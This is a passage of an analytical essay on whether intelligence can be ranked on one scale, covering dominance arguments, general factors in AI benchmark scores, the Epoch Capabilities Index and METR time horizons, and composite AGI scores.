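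The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was willing to suppose that intelligence has many dimensions, but he denied that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. A superintelligence, he wrote, "only needs to outperform us". He gave the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at the job than Felten, because each of them is far better than him at every one of those skills.

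This is dominance, and it defeats Kelly's claim as he stated it. One reader objected that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. The reader is right, and this matters because comparing minds by dominance still requires a list of tasks. But the comparison doesn't require the weights in the third premise, and its result stays the same however someone splits or merges the tasks, provided the winner also wins each piece.

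Felten thought machines would gradually surpass people in more and more dimensions, so there might never be a single day when machines overtook people. He thought this was already happening, because for years machines had been better at some things and people at others.

Kelly also criticized Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line. Bostrom does draw it that way, but according to MIRI, he says in a note that one could replace the line with a profile of cognitive abilities in many dimensions.

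### Trade-offs

Kelly has another argument, which Felten's baseball example doesn't address. Engineers can't make a machine best at everything, because improving one feature usually makes another worse. A Swiss army knife does many jobs tolerably and none of them very well. So perhaps a mind that beats people at everything is impossible to build. Kelly points out that 200 years of industry have produced machines that beat us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task that person does.

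A forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, gives a hypothetical example of such a trade-off. It scores each mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defines a mind's power as the product of the three scores. Suppose minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder who wants power should choose the most lopsided of the three.

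But the trade-off applies to minds that cost the same. If the builder spends more and multiplies the second mind's scores by two and a half, they become (50, 50, 12.5). This mind is as lopsided as before, but it beats (10, 10, 10) at everything. A superintelligence has to outdo people, whose brains are a fixed size, and it doesn't matter whether some specialised machine outdoes it in turn. The lack of an all-round physical machine is better evidence for Kelly, because it shows that two centuries of extra power have not been enough to produce one. But this may reflect what buyers wanted, since someone who needs a trench dug has little reason to pay for a digger that can also thread a needle.

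Another objection, from readers of the post, is that people have become chemical engineers, programmers and hundreds or thousands of other kinds of specialist, though evolution never produced a separate creature for any of those jobs. This is hard to explain if general minds specialise badly. The reply was that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, which leaves open how much more a mind with far more of both could achieve.

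### Whether humans are general

The linear model usually treats people as the standard example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) deny that people are general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that people mistake this for generality because they can't perceive their blind spots.

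Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. They say he is good at chess only for a human, since it isn't difficult today to write a program that plays far better. This is a fair point about human limits, but it also shows how well ranking works within one task. We can rank Carlsen and the program by having them play each other, without choosing any weights.

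LeCun had made the same case on a podcast, where he called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so with enough time, memory and data it could in theory learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

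Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They seem right that the theoretical sense of "general" is of little use here. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run any learning program too, so in this sense it is as general as a human brain. Hassabis's remark about hunting and gathering is the better argument, because it shows that human abilities extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them, even if they cover a small part of everything computable.

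This dispute matters less to the question of superintelligence than its tone suggests. If people are specialists, beating them at human activities is an easier target than being good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy can't excel at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would approach zero. But people are interested in a finite number of domains, so this argument doesn't rule out a system that excels at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill in skills that humans lack. This is fairly close to Bostrom's definition, except that it refers to learning rather than performance.

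They favour definitions based on learning partly because they think these provide a clear measure, how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But, as with Chollet's formula, one system could learn some tasks faster and another system other tasks, so somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each task.

### Size and strength

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody dated 1 April, presents seven arguments that machines can never be larger than people. One closely follows the argument from many dimensions. It claims that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning because it could refer to height, volume, weight or many other measures, and people vary on all of them. Any future machine will therefore be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others. This reasoning must be flawed, because container ships are larger than people in height, volume and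 weight.

Togelius objects that the jokes rely on intelligence being the same sort of thing as mass. The parody as a whole may rely on this, but the joke about largeness doesn't. Largeness in that joke has many dimensions, so a flagpole and a sumo wrestler can't be ranked without choosing between height and weight. The ship is larger than both because it exceeds them on every dimension anyone cares about. The parody can't show that a mind could likewise exceed others on every ability that matters. Building a bigger hull increases length, volume and weight together, but it takes evidence to know whether anything increases mental abilities together in the same way.

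Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on strength and intelligence offers some evidence that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. He regards concepts as bundles of useful correlations. He thinks the word "strength" is worth having because people with a strong grip also tend to have strong biceps and box well, and that people should drop the word if these traits were unrelated. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college admission test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands.

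If his figures are right and scores follow the usual bell curve, then when two people are picked at random, the one ahead in mathematics is also ahead on the verbal half about 76 per cent of the time, based on a correlation of 0.72. For grip strength, where the correlation is 0.76, the one with the stronger right hand also has the stronger left hand about 77 per cent of the time. The two cases are almost the same, as Alexander says. Even with only two tests, about a quarter of pairs in each case are like Tyson and Schwarzenegger, with each person ahead on one.

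Alexander extends the idea to other species and to machines. People do better than chimps, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-2. The animal comparisons add little evidence, since a fish scores nothing on either half and the SAT doesn't test skills at which other animals may beat people. He concedes that humans aren't smarter than chimps in every way, and that an AI might not be smarter than humans in every way. But he expects it to be smarter in enough ways for the comparison with humans and chimps to seem appropriate.

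### When a ranking needs no weights

A mind that dominates another ranks above it whatever the weights. Dominance should be rare between two minds that are equally able overall and have ten independent abilities. Each mind has an even chance of being better at any one ability, so the chance that the first is better at all ten is 1 in 1,024. The second has the same chance, so one dominates the other in 1 case out of 512, or about 0.2 per cent. In the other 99.8 per cent, which mind ranks higher depends on the weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are almost completely right about evenly matched minds of this kind.

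When test scores are correlated, one person is much more likely to dominate another, meaning to score higher on every test. In Thomson's imaginary population, whose ten test scores all correlate at 0.5, this happens in about 18 per cent of pairs of people.

Even when the abilities are independent, a mind with a large enough lead is likely to win every task. Suppose its average lead is the same in every task, but its actual lead varies from task to task along a bell curve. If the average lead is three times the *standard deviation*, which measures how much the lead varies, the stronger mind wins any particular task with a probability of 0.99865. The probability that it wins all ten tasks is 0.99865^10, or about 99 per cent, and for 100 tasks it is 0.99865^100, or about 87 per cent.

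| Average lead, in standard deviations | Wins one task | Wins all 10 | Wins all 100 | Wins at least 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 84% | 18% | almost 0% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 79% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The longer the list of tasks, the less likely the stronger mind is to win all of them. Even with a lead of three standard deviations, it wins all of 1,000 tasks only about 26 per cent of the time, so anyone who looks long enough can find a task where people still win. But a lead of only two standard deviations makes it nearly certain to win at least nine tasks in ten.

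These figures depend on the lead being similar everywhere and on the exceptions being unrelated. A savant violates the first condition, because it may be enormously ahead on half the tasks and behind on the rest. A mind with a gap in a widely used ability, such as remembering what happened yesterday, violates the second, because it will lose on a whole group of tasks together. So the calculation can't be used to predict whether real machines will dominate people. It does show that having many dimensions doesn't by itself prevent one mind from dominating another, and that whether one does depends on how large its lead is and how evenly that lead is spread.

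### A mind with one ordinary weakness

A hypothetical machine outdoes every human expert at every intellectual task except recognising a friend's voice on the telephone, which most people find easy. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on which kind of definition one uses.

If superintelligence means dominance, the machine isn't superintelligent. It also fails Good's definition if recognising voices is an intellectual activity, because his machine must far surpass people in *all* such activities. That seems too strict. Good cared about such a machine because it could design better machines, and this one can. By the same standard, people wouldn't be more intelligent than chimps, because chimps beat them at a few things.

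If superintelligence means a high average score, the machine qualifies, but so can a mind that is useless at nearly everything. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a person scores 10 on each. The machine scores 30 on 99 of them and 0 on voices, so it averages 29.7. A savant that scores 2,000 on one task and 0 on the other 99 averages 20, twice the person's average. Multiplying the scores, as the forum post does, would exclude the savant, but it would also rank the machine below the person, because the machine's zero on voices makes its product zero.

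Bostrom's definition requires near-dominance, in "virtually all domains of interest". It sensibly counts the machine, which wins in 99 domains out of 100, as superintelligent, but not the savant, which wins in one. Someone still has to decide how many exceptions to allow. In a diagram that Sotos drew to illustrate the definition, a superintelligence beats people in 17 domains out of 20, and a stricter reader might ask for 19. The percentage also depends on how domains are divided, but not enough to confuse these two cases. If voice recognition, the one domain the machine doesn't win, were divided into ten, the machine would still win 99 out of 109, or 91 per cent. The savant's one good domain would have to be divided into 891 for the savant to reach 90 per cent.

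AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that the borderline will be blurred. It compares locating it to finding the exact day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp. That day is impossible to identify, but nobody doubts that the child gets there. Chimps still have a few advantages over adult humans, but they survive because people let them.

A count of domains doesn't measure how much one weakness interferes with everything else. A reader of AGI Friday expects that AI systems will always have some odd weak spots but will learn to work around them, much as people turn on a light before they enter a dark room. The machine that can't recognise voices could ask who is calling. But the same reader thinks that a system attempting something really big will be hindered by the things it does very badly. For example, an impostor on the telephone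 could deceive that machine by lying about who is calling.

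## A general factor in AI benchmark results

Developers test hundreds of AI models on the same *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can use the scores to measure how evenly one model leads another across benchmarks, and to look for a general factor, as psychologists do with people's test scores.

### The early studies

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a large collection of language tasks. The factors were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the language modelling factor as covering tasks such as completing sentences, and the comprehension factor as covering a mixture of knowledge, common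 sense and deduction. The labels are loose, since some deduction puzzles were grouped under comprehension rather than reasoning, and 29 models is a small sample.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor in language models' benchmark scores. It accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent they give for people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts their sample at 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence" because they expected a truly general intelligence to appear in spatial tasks as well as verbal ones. They preferred "artificial general achievement" because the benchmarks seemed to measure mostly what the models had learned.

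A high percentage does not by itself show that machines are more general than people. If a school gave the same tests to pupils aged 5 to 18, the older ones would do better on all of them, which would produce a very large general factor. Sampling models from tiny to huge has the same effect. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to a lack of variety in the tests.

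In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few dimensions were enough to describe the performance of about 100 publicly available models. Families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned training computation into capability. Results on simple benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps.

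### Whether the factor is only progress over time

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a general factor might show only that AI has improved. Krakauer tested this with 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in those scores. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each score was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in these differences.

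So models that are good at one thing for their release date tend to be good at the others too. But a straight-line trend doesn't fully remove the effect of progress over time, and models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. Some of the 77 per cent may reflect the difference between expensive and cheap models.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title has much less support. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, added a second dimension, but admits that four models are too few to confirm this. Models from one short period also differ less, which weakens correlations just as it did among Guilford's university students. When Krakauer added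 newer models one at a time without dropping the old ones, the first component's share on these four benchmarks never fell below 90 per cent.

He also removed the general component from the five benchmarks and examined what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he took this as a sign of specialisation hidden under the general factor. Most of this pattern is an arithmetic effect of removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average. The remaining scores for each model must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the five benchmarks are equally variable, this alone makes the average correlation −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative, such as 0.59 between competition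 mathematics and graduate science, and 0.53 between school mathematics and programming.

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random swap order from one benchmark to another about 23 per cent of the time, much as two people do between the halves of the SAT. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Models of the same age must therefore swap order more than 23 per cent of the time.

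### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models from different years have seldom taken the same benchmarks. Developers drop a benchmark once their models score close to 100 per cent, and early models would have scored zero on the tests that replaced it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join the benchmarks together, which Epoch AI now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has one capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the expected score is

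score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The score follows an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50 per cent. The curve flattens near zero for much weaker models and near 100 for much stronger ones. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between.

Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. Both tests have a slope of 1. The old model scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we set at 0. The third model scores 88 per cent on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1 higher than the model's capability, at 3. The new model scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. It is therefore 3 units ahead of the old model, although the two took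 no test in common.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. Their method resembles the item response models that Michell and others have criticized, except that it treats each benchmark as a single question.

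Under the formula, the expected score rises with C on every benchmark, so the model with the higher C should do better on all of them. If each of two models beats the other on some benchmarks, some of those results will differ from the formula's predictions. Ho and colleagues wrote that the assumption of a single number is "of course not the case", but they adopted it for simplicity, to see how well it would work.

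The predictions were fairly accurate. They accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variance in the real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Results on single benchmarks sometimes departed from the pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

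The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry about how to divide up tasks therefore applies to the index as well as to philosophers' lists of abilities.

### Why 150 is not 15 per cent more than 130

Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as the gap C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten also leaves the scores unchanged. These versions fit the data equally well, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of puzzles about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets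 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This makes the index an interval scale, like Celsius, so the ratio between two scores depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is 15 per cent more. In the units of the original paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 46 per cent more. If Epoch AI had put the two models at 30 and 50, the difference would be 67 per cent. Epoch AI says that the absolute values are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are meaningful.

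The ratio of two gaps stays the same under any such change. In the paper's units, GPT-5 is 1.05 ahead of GPT-4 and 0.84 ahead of that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the first gap is 1.25 times the second. On a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, GPT-4 would be at 125. The gaps would be 25 and 20 points, and the first would still be 1.25 times the second.

The same gap in overall score corresponds to different gains on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, has a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a rise in overall score from 130 to 150 increases the expected score on WeirdML from 23 to 59 per cent, and on ARC-AGI from 4 to 72 per cent.

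In theory, according to Epoch AI, a jump of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because real scores roughly follow it. Someone could replace every C with e^C and every D with e^D, and rewrite the formula as

score = C^α / (C^α + D^α)

This version predicts the same scores as the old one for every model on every benchmark. But equal steps on the old scale become equal multiples on the new one, so a gain of one unit a year becomes growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Benchmark scores alone can't show which description is right. They can rank the models, but they support equal steps only if we assume a form for the curve.

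### Hours of human work

A measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, appears to avoid the problem because its unit is the hour. METR times people on a range of tasks. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about an hour, its *time horizon* is one hour.

Ho and colleagues compared the two measures by fitting a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models that had both, and checking it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, while the median single benchmark accounted for 62 per cent. This is good evidence that the general dimension is useful, because it predicts results on a different kind of test better than most benchmarks do. Their formula for the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. Applying it to GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives very different answers to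 how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, in the paper's units | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.7 |
| The same capability, in index points | 125 | 150 | 1.2 |
| Time horizon predicted from capability | 4 minutes | 3 hours | 48 |

Hours form a ratio scale, so they can be compared by ratio, and tasks at GPT-5's horizon take people about 48 times as long as tasks at GPT-4's. These hours measure how long people take, not how long the model works or how much it gets done, so the ratio doesn't show that GPT-5 is 48 times as capable. The horizons also depend on the chosen success rate. The same results give shorter horizons if models must succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

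An hour of human work is also not a uniform unit. A pocket calculator can do in seconds sums that would take a clerk a week, so its horizon would be at least a week if the tasks were all sums, and zero if they were all letters to customers. A model's horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR includes and which people do them, since an expert may take an hour over something that takes a beginner a day. Horsepower stopped depending on horses once Watt and Boulton had fixed its value, but nobody has found a way to do the same for an hour of thinking.

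### What remains after the general dimension

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in the data behind the index. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive.

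Burnham's figure is far below Krakauer's 90 per cent, probably in large part because they used different benchmarks. Krakauer's five are all written questions or short programs, while Burnham's also include understanding videos, operating a computer and running a factory in a video game. Filling in missing scores from similar models may even have inflated the general component, because it can hide differences between models.

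Burnham's next component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of work as an agent, such as office tasks on a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 lowest. Burnham called the component "Claudiness". He thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on models that write software as agents.

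GPT-5 was one of the most capable models in the data, yet it ranked last on this component. The component measures only the balance between a model's abilities after accounting for overall capability, so a low score doesn't mean GPT-5 is bad at agent work.

### Leading models that change places

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A model with 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. In September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

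| | General | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. It led overall but trailed in software engineering, so a user who wanted a model for programming would have had reason to prefer the one with the lower general score.

Even Astra's overall lead was small. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that a new version of the index gives better estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI now publishes a range for each model that should have a 90 per cent chance of containing its true position. OpenAI's o3 scores about 147, with a range of 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 145, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, and a lead of two points is smaller than the width of either. The ranges allow for noise in the scores but are calculated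 on the assumption that the formula is right, so they don't include any doubt about whether one number is enough.

Results differ more sharply between individual benchmarks. In the table OpenAI published with Astra in September 2026, Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools such as web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, reports that Astra led by 57.7 to 55.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. It also reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average over many tests, the opposite of Epoch AI's order.

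A new model is not always better at everything than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in long pieces of office work, Astra's analysis was better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its presentation was worse. Sol still led every other model on presentation.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes a task to the model and manages what the model can remember. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves and choose its own goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes that it has chosen to keep. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives this higher figure. If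 ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the S-shaped curve would place these two results about 30 points apart, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That estimate is unreliable, because scores close to 100 per cent are a poor guide to how far above the test a system is. But the difference between the results shows that a capability score measures a model and its harness together.

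A ranking is harder to dispute when the lead is larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, eight points above Astra's score in September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model also took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, with 65. Both indices therefore put Fable 5.2 first, although they had ranked Astra and Fable 5.1 differently.

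### Why models have a general factor

A general factor in people could come from one ingredient or from a large pool of small abilities, as in Thomson's model, and we can't tell which from the correlations. Burnham describes a similar choice for AI. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that do everything. He points out that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

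Training computation is the obvious candidate for a common cause, and the easiest to test because researchers can measure it without looking at benchmark results. Ho and colleagues compared models within Meta's Llama families, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. Ten times the computation added about 0.4 to a model's capability in the paper's units, over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Within a family, more computation seems to make a model better in general, as it should if computation is a common cause.

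The link is looser between families. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold each year as methods have improved, though their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Ilić and Gignac compared their general factor with the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model, a rough guide to its size. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, size explained only 25 per cent of the variance in the factor.

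In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different single measure, *perplexity*. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Developers calculate it after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. He also objected that the figures for different companies' models are hard to compare, because the models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data.

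OpenAI's figures are also evidence against perplexity as the one ingredient. Mowshowitz reads them as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The evidence is limited because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and a change in how they divide text may have affected the graph. If Mowshowitz is right, at least two ingredients can raise general capability, and developers can add either one without much of the other.

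The models' similar architecture can't directly explain why some of them beat others, since nearly all of them are *transformers*. The shared design could still matter indirectly, if it is the reason that extra computation improves many abilities at once.

Krakauer points out that developers all draw on overlapping collections of text from the internet. The text they share can't create differences between their models, but differences in the amount and quality of their data could affect many benchmarks together, because a large collection contains mathematics, law, programming and much else. That would be close to Thomson's model, with each benchmark drawing on a sample of an AI's training data.

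The choice of benchmarks affects the size of the factor, as the gap between Burnham's result and Krakauer's suggests. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and train their models to do well on them, on a larger scale than schoolchildren prepare for psychologists' tests. A company with enough money can do this for every well-known benchmark, and its model will then appear to have a lot of general capability. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers who release their models' weights do this more aggressively than others, so its index may overrate those models.

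Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on software and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one ability governed everything. But early language models are evidence against it, since they learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text and still overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

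Experiments could distinguish the two worlds better for machines than for people, because a developer can train two copies of one model differently. If extra training in mathematics also made a copy better at law and at planning a journey, that would be evidence for the deep world. Burnham suggests another test, which doesn't require access to the training: devising a benchmark for something very unusual and seeing whether models' scores on it follow their general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for a model.

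## Composite scores and the choice of how to average

Epoch AI's index combines whichever benchmarks developers have run, and a computer fits the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes to the scores. Other researchers start with a list of abilities that a generally intelligent mind should have, test a system on each one, and combine the results into a *composite score*. They choose the abilities and their weights themselves. They also choose how to average, which determines how far a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another.

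### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 and defined their own ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

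| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories. The tests include naming a person the system met yesterday and summarising the ending of a novel the user showed it the day before. Both models also lost all four points for avoiding *hallucinations*, which are made-up facts. In reasoning, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for working out rules from examples, and the single point for adapting when the tester says only whether each answer is right.

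In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score of 57 is for a 2025 model, not for the best models released since.

The score can't measure superintelligence, because no ability can earn more than 10 points. GPT-5 already has all 10 for mathematics, and a machine that proved theorems that no living mathematician could would get the same 10. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words. Extending their score to superintelligence would require removing the limit, and then a very high score in one ability could outweigh failure in all the others.

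### What different weights change

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests giving more weight to abilities that are more central in human test results. Reasoning counts for 14 per cent, mathematics and general knowledge for 13 each, and speed for only 6. With these weights, GPT-4's score rises from 27 to 30 and GPT-5's from 57 to 64. *From Checklists to Clusters* recommends that developers publish both scores and report how they differ.

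A composite score also depends on how its designer divides up the abilities. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, storing and retrieving long-term memories belong to one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had counted them as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61.

No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as well on all ten abilities. The weights affect only how close GPT-5 seems to be to AGI. It would score 100 if all the weight were on mathematics and 0 if all the weight were on storing memories. So the score is reliable for ranking these two models, but much less reliable for measuring how far GPT-5 is from AGI.

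Taking the list of abilities from psychology has an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory came before the dispute over AGI, so a developer can't pass by picking the abilities that suit its system. But the paper distinguishes the origin of the list from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight them for AI. I would add that psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ, so their list could leave out something that every healthy adult can do and a machine can't.

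### When strength can make up for weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Jensen, compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower and argue that an artificial mind, like an engine, is ultimately limited by its weakest components. Their score doesn't reflect this because it is a sum, so ten points for mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

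Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to average. It uses a family of *generalised means*, which for scores s₁ to sₙ have the formula

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

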